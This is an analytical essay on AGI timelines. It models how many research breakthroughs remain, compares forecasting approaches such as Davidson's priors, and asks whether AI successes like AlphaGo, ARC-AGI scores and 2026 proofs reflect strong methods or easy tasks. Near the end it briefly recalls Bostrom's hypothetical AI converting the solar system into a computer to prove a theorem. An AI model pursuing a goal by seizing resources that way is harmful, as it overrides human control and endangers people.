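In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and full internet access to answer each one. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results as conference submissions. The agent did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

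The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, so a lack of ideas wasn't the main trouble. But they dismissed these directions after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

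Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have long argued for slower progress, co-wrote the paper. Still, tests by other groups support the same conclusion. The company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The best models did much better than the rest, but none found a fundamentally new method. In November, Hong found that even the newest models reused existing ideas in research tasks and relied on their first attempts.

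METR's November results show the same split. Kinniment and colleagues found that the models that failed to design a useful evaluation usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, because success is hard to define and slow to confirm. The Riemann hypothesis had an exact statement, and a proof of it is either valid or not, but nobody can state the missing idea in AI that precisely.

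AI could speed up breakthroughs by running experiments, even if people still have to supply the key ideas. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, describes roughly this division of labour in some projects, where AI systems propose and test ideas while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. How much this speeds up breakthroughs depends on how much of the delay comes from experiments rather than human judgement.

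### Ideas that have to come in order

Benson-Tilsen doubts that extra workers of any kind would help much. The researcher Carl Shulman argues that AGI is especially likely to arrive in this period because computing power for AI has been growing about four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history. In *Views on when AGI comes*, Benson-Tilsen replies that this argument works only if all the necessary inputs are growing that fast. He thinks one of them, deep thinking about the nature of intelligence, has grown only a little, because many of the new researchers think alike and work on scaling or varying existing ideas.

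He also expects many insights to depend on earlier ones, so that "sequential progress can barely be sped up with more bodies". Suppose ten ideas are missing and each takes one team an average of 13 years to find. Ten teams, each working on a different idea, would find them all in about 38 years on average. If nobody can start on an idea until the previous one is found, only one team can work at a time, and the search takes an average of 130 years.

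Recent history partly supports him. Reasoning models needed strong language models, which needed something like the transformer, so nobody could have built them in 2010 by hiring more people. But much of the time between those steps was spent on scaling, which money did speed up. Teams can also try rival approaches to the same idea, so each step arrives sooner even when the steps have to come in order.

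His objection applies to adding more workers, but AI could also provide faster ones. A system that thought through a problem in a day instead of a year would speed up work on ideas that build on one another as well as on separate ones, except where it had to wait for experiments. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were fast, but they gave up on the hard parts in ten hours.

The order of discovery matters more when more ideas are missing. If ten are missing, Benson-Tilsen's objection is serious, and a huge increase in researchers might bring AGI only a little closer. Byrnes believes only one is missing. In that case, no other discovery has to come first, and every additional group that tries something different improves the chance of finding it soon.

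## What probability models say about the remaining number

What people learn from a breakthrough about how many more are needed depends on their priors. Suppose the next breakthrough arrives and AGI doesn't follow. Someone who was sure that only one was missing was wrong. Someone who was sure that five were missing now thinks four are, and someone with no firm opinion may learn nothing about how many remain.

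Let *N* be the total number of breakthroughs needed from now on, and let *k* be the number that have arrived by some later date without AGI. Assume for the moment that at least one is needed and that AGI arrives with the last of them. Then *N* is greater than *k*, and *N* − *k* breakthroughs remain.

### Four made-up priors

The table shows the expected remaining number under four priors. They are illustrations made up for comparison, and none is anyone's published forecast.

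| Prior over *N* | Before any breakthrough | After 1 without AGI | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die: each breakthrough has a 1-in-20 chance of being the last | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Poisson: about five, give or take two | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Heavy-tailed: probably one, but possibly very many | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Mixed: half "one more", half the die | 10.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The die comes from a reader's comment under Yudkowsky's 2017 essay. If you roll a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, you should expect to need 20 rolls. After a hundred failures you should still expect 20 more, and the same is true just before the roll that succeeds. Mathematicians call this a geometric distribution, with

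chance that *N* is more than *n* = (19/20)^*n*

Under this prior, Yudkowsky's strong claim is exactly right. The next breakthrough leaves people where they were, unless it happens to be the last.

But the die is an odd model of research, because it assumes that every breakthrough has the same chance of being the last, that people know that chance, and that earlier breakthroughs don't make later ones more likely to succeed. The die doesn't fit reasoning models, which built on earlier breakthroughs. It is closer to Byrnes's picture, in which one idea matters and most others do little to help anyone find it.

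The Poisson prior suits someone with a rough list of missing parts. The expected remainder falls by less than one with each breakthrough, because each one that doesn't produce advanced AI makes it more likely that the list was too short. Someone who originally expected five breakthroughs in total would, after five without reaching advanced AI, expect 2.3 more, for a total of 7.3. People who think breakthroughs narrow the number down and people who think they uncover new obstacles could therefore both be right under this prior.

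Under the heavy-tailed prior,

chance that *N* is more than *n* = 2 / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2))

There is a two-in-three chance that the next breakthrough is the last, but if it isn't, the outlook gets worse. To find the expected remainder after *k* breakthroughs, add up the chances of needing more than 0, 1, 2 and so on, given that *k* were not enough:

(*k* + 1)(*k* + 2) × [1/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)) + 1/((*k* + 2)(*k* + 3)) + …]

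Each fraction in the brackets can be written as a difference, such as 1/(*k* + 1) − 1/(*k* + 2), so nearly all the terms cancel and the sum is 1/(*k* + 1). The expected number of breakthroughs remaining is *k* + 2, which rises by one after each breakthrough.

This prior is equivalent to a die with an unknown number of faces. Let *p* be the chance that any given breakthrough is the last, and suppose that nobody knows *p* but that higher values are more likely, in proportion to their size (a Beta(2,1) distribution). The chance that *n* breakthroughs are not enough is then the average of (1 − *p*)^*n* over this distribution, which is 2 / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)). Each breakthrough that isn't enough is evidence that *p* is small, so the average estimate of *p* falls from 2/3 at the start to 1/4 after five failures. (Similar reasoning about years, with a slightly different prior, gives Lindy's law.)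 So if breakthroughs are like rolls of a die, Yudkowsky's claim holds exactly only for people who know the odds, because everyone else has reason to become more pessimistic after each failure.

The mixed prior describes someone torn between thinking one more breakthrough will be enough and having little idea how many are needed. The expected number of remaining breakthroughs is 10.5. If the next one doesn't bring AGI, that rules out the optimistic half of the prior, and the expected number rises to 20.

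One rule covers all four priors:

expected remainder afterwards = (expected remainder before − 1) / (1 − chance that this breakthrough was the last)

The estimate rises if the chance of success was greater than one divided by the expected remainder, and falls if it was smaller. For the die, both are 1/20, so the estimate stays the same.

Under the rule, two people who agree on the most likely number of breakthroughs can revise their estimates in opposite directions after the same breakthrough, if one of them also sees a small chance that many more are needed. In January 2026 Hassabis expected one or two more big breakthroughs. If one and two are equally likely, the average is 1.5, and it falls to 1 after one breakthrough without AGI. Suppose someone else gives 45 per cent each to one and two, and the last 10 per cent to twenty. Their average is 3.35, and it rises to about 4.3 after one breakthrough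 without AGI.

### What people can expect to learn

Under the heavy-tailed prior, every disappointing breakthrough raises the estimate, but raising it in advance would be a mistake because the next breakthrough may not disappoint. The expected total starts at 2. There is a two-thirds chance that the total is 1, and a one-third chance that AGI doesn't follow the first breakthrough and the expected total becomes 4. The weighted average of these outcomes is 2.

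The same holds for any consistent set of beliefs. Evidence can move an estimate up or down, but nobody should expect it, on average, to move in a particular direction. Yudkowsky himself called this "conservation of expected evidence" in 2007. People who confidently predict that the next success will reveal obstacles nobody has thought of should already include those obstacles in their estimate of the total, so the estimate shouldn't change much when the obstacles appear.

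Uncertainty is often measured by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. As long as the variance is finite, evidence never increases it on average, though a particular result can. For the die, the variance of the remaining number is 380. After the next breakthrough, there is a 1-in-20 chance that AGI has arrived and the variance is zero, and a 19-in-20 chance that it is still 380, which gives an average of 361. The average falls only because the next breakthrough might be the last, so people learn nothing about the remaining number unless AGI arrives.

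With the mixed prior, the variance is 280 before a breakthrough. It falls to about 181 on average, but rises to 380 if AGI doesn't follow. So a person can be right to expect to learn from a breakthrough and still end up less certain. With the Poisson prior, by contrast, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) falls from 2.2 to 1.4 over five breakthroughs. The heavy-tailed prior has infinite variance, so the result that variance falls on average doesn't apply to it.

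All these calculations assume that people can tell at once whether a breakthrough was the last. In practice, developing a new method takes years, as it did with the transformer. Under the mixed prior, the expected number remaining right after a breakthrough is 9.5. If the final breakthrough has only an even chance of leading to AGI within a year, that number rises to about 12.9 after a year without AGI, and towards 20 as the wait continues. Much of the information therefore comes from the time that passes without AGI after a breakthrough, when supporters of the new method can reasonably say that it needs more work.

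### Forecasting from failure alone

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, tries to forecast AGI without examining the details of AI research. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and heard each year only how much effort and computing power had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He asked what that person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive. He counts a system as AGI only if it costs no more than a human doing the same work.

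He started with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(*n* + 2), as if you had seen one success and one failure before you started. Counting each year as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The chance of AGI in the next year was therefore 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 was about 20 per cent.

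Davidson thought this was much too high. By the same rule, the founders of the field should have given themselves a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 91 per cent within ten. He replaced Laplace's starting chance of 1/2 with one based on how long other ambitious technologies had taken, and settled on about 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The chance of success after *n* failed years is then

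1 / (300 + *n*)

which was 1/364 after 64 years. This gives 4 per cent by 2036. When he measured attempts by growth in research effort or computing power instead of calendar years, the figure rose. His central estimate was 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100.

Sixty-four years of failure lowered the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/364. The size of the drop depends on how firmly someone holds the starting estimate, which Davidson expresses as a number of "virtual successes". In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a starting estimate of 1/100 falls to 1/200 after a hundred failures with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson mostly used one virtual success. He concluded that "we've been trying for ages" is a poor reason to think AGI is very unlikely soon. Anyone who gave it much less than a 5 per cent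 chance by 2036 would need another reason, such as having thought from the start that it would take many centuries.

He was suspicious of Lindy's law for the same reason. We know enough about buildings to expect one that has stood for a month to stand for much longer than another month.

Davidson meant his figures as a starting point, to be adjusted for evidence about AI itself. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), notes that his approach generally gives later dates than models built on technical trends. This is unsurprising, since his figures leave out advances such as GPT-3, and a breakthrough that doesn't produce AGI counts as another failure in his model.

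### When only one step may remain

Davidson also considered versions in which AGI requires several separate abilities or breakthroughs. In one, researchers can work on them in any order, and the chance that all are finished by a given date is the product of the chances for each. In another, researchers must finish each one before starting the next.

These versions didn't make a large difference, though he had expected them to, or at least thought readers might. To compare them fairly, he kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years the same, at about 25 per cent. The chance of AGI by 2036 was then 4.2 per cent with one requirement, 5.4 per cent with two and 6.9 per cent with a hundred. Many requirements make success unlikely in the early decades, so more of the 25 per cent falls in the later ones. The sequential version behaved similarly. After about 50 years, its yearly chance of AGI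 was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

A model that starts with a hundred steps and a model that starts with one give similar forecasts because the person in isolation never hears how many steps are finished. As Davidson points out, only one step might remain.

The forecast changes enormously once someone learns how many steps are left. Davidson calculated the chances for independent steps that had all resisted 64 years of effort, using Laplace's generous starting chance for each:

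| Steps known to remain in 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

If three steps remain instead of one, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to a twenty-fifth, but the chance by 2120 falls only to about a third. The number of remaining steps therefore matters most to people who expect AGI soon. Anyone confident of AGI within ten years must also be fairly confident that very few steps remain, or that the steps aren't independent.

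Davidson thought independence was a strong assumption and used an extreme case to show why. If AGI needs 1,000 steps and researchers have finished 997, the model still puts the chance of finishing the last three by 2036 at 0.8 per cent. The 997 finished steps don't affect this estimate, and the last three are treated as hard only because they are unfinished.

The opposite assumption is that all 1,000 steps have the same unknown chance of being solved in any year. Solving 997 of them in 64 years would then be strong evidence that the chance is about 9 per cent a year, and that the last three took longer by chance. The probability of finishing them by 2036 would be about 46 per cent, more than fifty times as high as under the previous assumption.

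Neither assumption is realistic. The last steps are likely to be harder than the ones already finished, as Bar-Hillel found with machine translation, but successes on other problems should still count as some evidence. In AI the evidence is mixed, since language models solved many problems at once but left continual learning unsolved. Grouping continual learning with the solved problems will make a forecast too optimistic, while treating it as wholly separate will ignore the chance that better models make an old proposal work.

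### Watching the clock or counting breakthroughs

Davidson suggested that it might be most interesting to model uncertainty about the number of steps, but left that to others. Maresca (2025) did so in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, an economics paper about how the prospect of transformative AI might raise interest rates. In this model, transformative AI needs *n* breakthroughs, where *n* is uncertain but lies between a minimum and a maximum. The breakthroughs differ in difficulty, and each month there is another chance of achieving one.

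Maresca chose the model's settings to match existing forecasts of the date, so the model can't be evidence about how many breakthroughs remain. A few hard breakthroughs can give much the same dates as a larger number of easy ones. The households in the model also learn only from the passing of time. Each year without transformative AI, they shift their probability to later years. Maresca mentions a possible extension in which they would also count breakthroughs.

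Counting breakthroughs can be very informative when the prior sets a firm upper limit on how many are needed. Suppose AGI needs one, two, three, four or five breakthroughs, with equal probability, and they arrive at random about once a decade. Twenty years pass without AGI. Someone who knows only how much time has passed should expect about 2.3 more breakthroughs, which would take about 23 years. Someone who has counted them should expect three more if none has arrived, two more if two have, and one more if four have, which would take 30, 20 or 10 years. In the die example, counting would not improve the forecast.

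### Counting the insights already found

In 2018, researchers at the Median Group compiled a list of major insights in the history of AI and built an interactive model based on it. The user guesses what fraction of the necessary insights people have already found, and the model calculates how long the rest will take at the historical rate. According to Epoch AI's review of timeline models, the list includes discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1990s network design for handling sequences, and the model assumes that insights have arrived at a steady rate since 1945.

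The arithmetic has a convenient feature. If people have found a fraction *f* of the insights since 1945, and keep finding them at the same rate, then

years still to go = years since 1945 × (1 − *f*) / *f*

The estimate no longer depends on the number of insights on the list. In 2026, someone who thinks we have found half of them should expect to wait another 81 years. The wait is about 20 years if we have found 80 per cent, and about four if we have found 95 per cent. Two people who agree on the fraction found will get the same date even if one counts thirty past insights and the other three hundred, as long as each uses the same standard for past and future insights. This avoids much of the difficulty of deciding what counts as one breakthrough.

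The model turns an opinion about *f* into a date, but it doesn't help anyone choose *f*, which is what people are arguing about. Brockman would put *f* near 100 per cent, and Benson-Tilsen has almost no idea what it is.

Users who don't want to pick a fraction can use a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed prior. The chance that the total is more than *x* times the number found so far is then 1/*x*^*a*, where a smaller *a* means a heavier tail. With *a* = 1, the median number remaining equals the number already found. With *a* = 0.25, it is fifteen times as large. In both cases, the median number remaining grows in proportion to the number of insights found without reaching AGI.

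Epoch AI reports that the model gives a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 15 per cent by 2100, with a median later than the year 3000. A Pareto prior with *a* at about 0.25 roughly reproduces those figures. The very late median therefore comes mostly from the prior's heavy tail, and provides little information about the history of AI. When Epoch's staff compared five explicit models, they gave this one only 3 per cent of their total weight, and Davidson's 28 per cent. Epoch also points out that the assumed steady rate of discovery could be too high, because researchers may have found the easy insights first, or too low, because growing investment may speed up discovery.

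### Multiplying the steps together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reached a much lower estimate in their Open Philanthropy essay contest entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They listed ten events that had to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Their endpoint was AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale.

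| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
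| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Only the first two entries are mainly about missing ideas, and together they have a probability of 24 per cent. The other eight reduce the overall estimate to 0.4 per cent. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had been certain in 2023 that both ideas would arrive in time, their estimate would have risen to 1.7 per cent. Most of their pessimism was about costs, factories and politics, so a person could accept the whole table and still think that very few breakthroughs remain. Their estimate is also lower because their endpoint requires robots, which AGI as most of this debate defines it does not.

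They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds" and named two ways the method could be unfair. One is by overlooking alternative routes. If there were two independent ways to find the algorithms, each with a 60 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 84 per cent.

The other mistake is to forget that each probability should assume success in the steps before it. For example, ten steps with an 80 per cent chance each have a joint probability of 11 per cent if they are independent. But if success at the first makes each of the others 95 per cent likely, the joint probability is 50 per cent. This is Davidson's problem of independence again. A world that has invented human-level algorithms would have much more reason to build chip factories and much more help in designing robots.

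Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed they had avoided both mistakes. They assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build factories and power plants much faster than today's, but also that success would make some things worse, because governments would rush to regulate and rivals might go to war. That is a fair point against critics who assume that every correction must raise the overall probability. Still, it's hard to assign probabilities to ten successive worlds, each less like ours, without falling back on assumptions about the present one. A list of steps helps show where two people disagree, but I would be less confident in the product, since a modest error repeated in ten factors becomes a large one when they are multiplied.

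### Soon or much later

Many people who work on AI think AGI has a good chance of arriving within a few years, but expect a long wait if it doesn't. Benson-Tilsen objected that a hazard rate should not start high and then fall like that. Whether he's right depends on how many more breakthroughs people believe are needed, and a simple model shows how this pattern can arise.

This example assumes a 50 per cent chance that no more breakthroughs are needed, in which case AGI takes four years on average and its chance of arriving at any moment stays the same until it does. It assumes a 50 per cent chance that exactly four are needed, one after another, at about one a decade. The figures below are for someone who updates these chances using only how much time has passed without AGI.

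| Years without AGI | Chance that none was needed | Expected number remaining | Chance of AGI in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 11% |
| 5 | 22% | 2.7 | 5% |
| 10 | 8% | 2.8 | 2.3% |
| 15 | 2% | 2.6 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 1% | 2.4 | 2.3% |
| 40 | 0% | 1.8 | 4.5% |

In this model, the hazard rate falls to its lowest point after about 15 years and then rises again, so a forecast of "soon or much later" can be consistent. People can also learn about the remaining number without a breakthrough. Five years of scaling without AGI lower the probability that scaling is enough from 50 to 22 per cent.

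Benson-Tilsen mainly objected to how sharply people expect the hazard rate to fall, and the model partly supports him. The early hump takes about a decade to fade, because methods that are going to work can take longer than anyone planned. The rate would drop suddenly only if we knew how long success should take. If AGI were certain to arrive within four years whenever no breakthroughs were needed, the rate would reach 20 per cent in the fourth year and fall to about 0.1 per cent in the fifth. Benson-Tilsen accepts such a forecast from someone with a specific method in mind, if that method's failure would show that nothing similar could work. He says nobody has described such a method to him.

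A slowdown in spending could also lower the hazard rate. In one version of Davidson's model, each 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computing used to train an AI counts as an attempt at AGI. If computing power went back to its historical growth rate, about a quarter of the recent one, there would be about a quarter as many attempts each year, and the hazard rate would fall roughly in proportion. Forecasters who expect chips, electricity or money to run short around a particular date therefore have a reason to expect the hazard rate to drop fairly quickly around then, even if they have no opinion about missing ideas.

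That wouldn't explain why the rate should rise again decades later. In the model above, it rises because exactly four breakthroughs are needed, and after forty years most of them have probably arrived. If every number from one to seven were equally likely, the average would still be four, but most of the second hump would disappear. The yearly chance would fall to a low of just over 2 per cent and still be under 3 per cent after forty years. So to predict a pronounced second hump, a forecaster needs a fairly firm belief about how many breakthroughs remain, and few of the people who forecast "soon or much later" say they have one.

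## Whether a success shows a strong method or an easy task

All of these models assume that people can tell when a breakthrough has arrived. But people see only a success, such as a program winning at chess, and have to work out what explains it. When AI does something that seemed to need general intelligence, either AI is closer to general intelligence than people thought, or the task was easier than they thought.

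The four views first disagree on whether a success shows a strong method or an easy task. A strong method will probably do other things as well, so some ideas that people expected to need may be unnecessary, leaving fewer breakthroughs to make. If the task was easy, the success shows only that a supposed milestone wasn't on the way to AGI. People who think breakthroughs narrow down the number remaining tend to credit the method, while those who expect further obstacles tend to think the task was easy.

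### Looking inside the program

Bayes's rule gives a way to weigh the two explanations. Take a task that AI can't yet do, and suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives a 5 per cent chance that a strong general method now exists and a 20 per cent chance that the task has a shortcut nobody has noticed. If neither is true, AI will fail at the task. A strong method would succeed within the year 80 per cent of the time, and a shortcut would lead to success only 40 per cent of the time, because somebody has to find it.

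AI then succeeds. Multiplying the starting probability of each explanation by the chance of success under it gives 4 per cent for the strong method and 8 per cent for the easy task, so the easy task is twice as likely. The person then reads how the program works. Suppose 90 per cent of programs that exploit a shortcut are full of parts built for that one task, compared with 10 per cent of programs that use a strong general method.

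| | Strong method | Easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Before the success | 5% | 20% |
| After the success | 33% | 67% |
| After finding many parts built for the task | 5% | 95% |
| After finding hardly any | 82% | 18% |

The success alone raises the chance of a strong method from 5 to 33 per cent. Examining how the method works then either returns that chance to 5 per cent or raises it to 82 per cent, so this examination provides most of the information.

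This works only if people can examine the method. Suppose a company says its system is general but won't explain how it works. If it would say this 60 per cent of the time when it was true and 40 per cent of the time when it was false, the claim would raise the chance that the method is strong only from 33 to 43 per cent.

### Why early successes flatter AI

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that if AI did something impressive in 1974, it was because the task had an easy solution, since AI in 1974 wasn't very good. People are unsure how hard each task is, so the first impressive tasks that AI manages will be the ones whose difficulty they most overestimated. He therefore thought critics had a point when they stopped calling something intelligent as soon as a machine could do it, which people in AI often complain is moving the goalposts.

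Suppose people think each of 100 tasks requires an AI at level 100 on some scale of ability, but the levels actually required run evenly from 51 to 150. At level 60, AI can do ten of the tasks, and anyone who judges it by those ten will put it at level 100. At level 100, it can do half of them, and that judgement is correct. At level 140, it can do ninety, but anyone who judges it by the ten it still fails will think it hasn't reached level 100. Because AI first succeeds at the tasks that are easier than people thought, it looks more capable than it is early on. Later it looks less capable than it is, because the remaining tasks are harder than people thought.

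One remedy is to estimate a task's difficulty from its features rather than from how impressive it looks when a person does it. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 work tasks on features such as how much data exists about them and how much they depend on knowledge that people can't put into words. The index rated science and management as more exposed to automation than maintenance, farming and construction, and better-paid work as generally more exposed. If that is right, people who judge difficulty by status and salary will be too impressed when AI does science.

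The selection argument weakens when one method succeeds on many unrelated tasks, especially tasks chosen in advance. If one task in ten has a hidden shortcut, the chance that five unrelated tasks chosen in advance all have one is 1 in 100,000. For example, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and improves the ones that score best. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Because the researchers reported the failures too, readers can see that they didn't pick only the easy problems.

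But the odds are 1 in 100,000 only if people's mistakes about different tasks are unrelated. People may have overestimated the difficulty of every task with an answer that a computer can check. AlphaEvolve needs a way to score each attempt, so all 67 problems were of that kind.

### Chess and Go

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, guessed in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. After an early version of Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought, but now realised it didn't.

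Deep Blue's design made it easy to conclude that chess did not require a general method. Its 480 specialised chips could only analyse chess positions, together processing up to 200 million a second. IBM's engineers wrote thousands of rules for judging a position, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. Yudkowsky wrote that people learned something about progress in AI from its 1997 win, but mostly learned that a machine can play superb chess without techniques that carry over to much else.

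AlphaGo's win in 2016 looked much the same from outside. Some people had said AI would master Go only shortly before AGI, as others had said of chess. After reading DeepMind's paper, though, Yudkowsky thought he was learning more about the method than about Go. DeepMind had trained one neural network on about 30 million positions from human games to suggest moves, and another on games AlphaGo played against itself to predict who would win. It combined both networks with a search through possible moves. AlphaGo had some features made for Go, but neural networks and search were useful for many other things.

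Later results supported him. Within a week of his essay, DeepMind published a version that learned Go from the rules, without any human games. Deep Blue could not have learned the Japanese game shogi, but by December the same DeepMind algorithm had also learned both shogi and chess, reaching a superhuman level in each within a day.

Yudkowsky also concluded from AlphaGo that human learning is easier to match than he had thought, which complicates the choice between a strong method and an easy task. If the brain's way of learning were very hard to match, he would have expected to see that in Go, and he didn't. If he is right, the task was easier than expected and AGI was also closer, because people had overestimated human intelligence.

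Still, chess, shogi and Go all have exact rules and clear results, so a program can play itself millions of times and score every game correctly. AlphaZero's success showed that its method worked across tasks of this kind. Language models, which did far more to make AI general, came from a different line of research.

### A test built to resist shortcuts

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 so that a high score would be less likely to reflect an easy task. Each puzzle shows a few small coloured grids and how they change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old ones shouldn't help much. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much larger and better model, got only 5 per cent in 2024. That June, Chollet argued that language models mostly retrieve memorised patterns,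 and that the excitement about them had delayed AGI.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet changed his mind about what such models could do. He called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and said the earlier GPT models had given people no reason to expect it. He also said o3 wasn't AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he predicted that its score might drop below 30 per cent on the next version of the test, which people would still find easy.

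No one outside OpenAI could inspect o3 properly. Chollet guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, much as AlphaZero searches through moves, but researchers at OpenAI said it was simply a language model with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the test's public training puzzles, so its training covered the format but not the puzzles used to score it.

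ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following month scored about 3 per cent on it. That fits Chollet's prediction, although this version used much less computing power than the one he had tested. The low score suggests that part of o3's first score came from puzzles that were easier than they seemed. But by the end of 2025 the best models had passed 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 too.

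The first version went unbeaten for five years. Only months after ARC-AGI-3 came out in 2026, GPT-6 Astra got nearly full marks in its better set-up. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, points out that OpenAI's launch chart compared this score with those of older models tested under worse conditions. Even so, the selection argument is weaker here than it was for chess, since the tasks in each new version are chosen because current AI fails them. But companies know about the test and can prepare for it. Chollet's standard for AGI allows for this, since he says AGI will have arrived when nobody can make new tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

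### The proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI settled a series of well-known mathematical problems:

| Month | Result | Area | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős unit distance conjecture disproved | Geometry | A language model from OpenAI |
| July | Jacobian conjecture disproved | Algebra | Claude Fable 5, with Levent Alpöge |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem settled | Fluid flow | An internal OpenAI model |
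| October | 706 results released at once | Many | OpenAI's systems |
| October | Quantum Yang–Mills theory shown to be well defined | Physics | OpenAI's systems |
| November | Riemann hypothesis proved | Number theory | Claude, with Levent Alpöge |

These systems are far more general than Deep Blue or AlphaGo. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture with Fable, a model that also writes software. The results also come from areas of mathematics that have little in common, so one lucky shortcut can't explain them all.

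The number 706 is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how many problems OpenAI tried. Solving 706 out of 800 would show a much stronger method than solving 706 out of 50,000. A success can also depend partly on earlier human work, as the Yang–Mills proof does. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward. A committee of outside experts, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, accepted it in November but said that the earlier work had not received proper credit.

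The strongest case for crediting the method is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that, roughly, prime numbers never stray far from their expected pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that people could reasonably ask whether earlier AI proofs were of famous problems that happened to be easier for AI. Yudkowsky thinks they can't ask that about Riemann, because for three decades it was the result people most often named in advance as a warning sign. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

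The person who made the selection argument thinks that it no longer explains the evidence. Naming a task beforehand does help, as he says, but people had also named chess and Go beforehand. Warning signs are a list of tasks too, and the first to appear will tend to be the tasks whose difficulty people most overestimated. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis before it can reliably empty a stranger's dishwasher, a task that Yudkowsky's own panel listed in 2017. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) mentions Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that made Riemann a symbol of dangerous AI. Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into a computer to prove the hypothesis. His scenario was about what such an AI might do with a hard goal, and it doesn't imply that only such an AI could find a proof.

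Surprise at a success also doesn't show whether the method was strong or the task was easy. According to Mowshowitz, just before Alpöge announced his proof, forecasters on the site Metaculus had predicted one in 2035. They were wrong about something, but a hidden shortcut would have surprised them as much as a powerful method.

### What the proof itself can show

Alpöge's letter about the discovery gives more detail on who did what. He had found a simple way to get a related, easier result by combining two ideas, and he steered the work towards a similar situation for prime numbers. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Its most startling suggestion was to repeat a standard construction √*X* times for primes up to *X*, or a thousand times for primes up to a million. His timeline covers 41 days and begins with an announcement by OpenAI, so he and Claude also had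 a rival's work to build on.

A third candidate for the credit is Alpöge, who was also behind the Jacobian result and, with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes. If Claude needs somebody like him to choose the right direction, that may be one of the abilities it still lacks. The proofs that OpenAI released in bulk suggest that such guidance isn't always necessary, at least for less famous problems.

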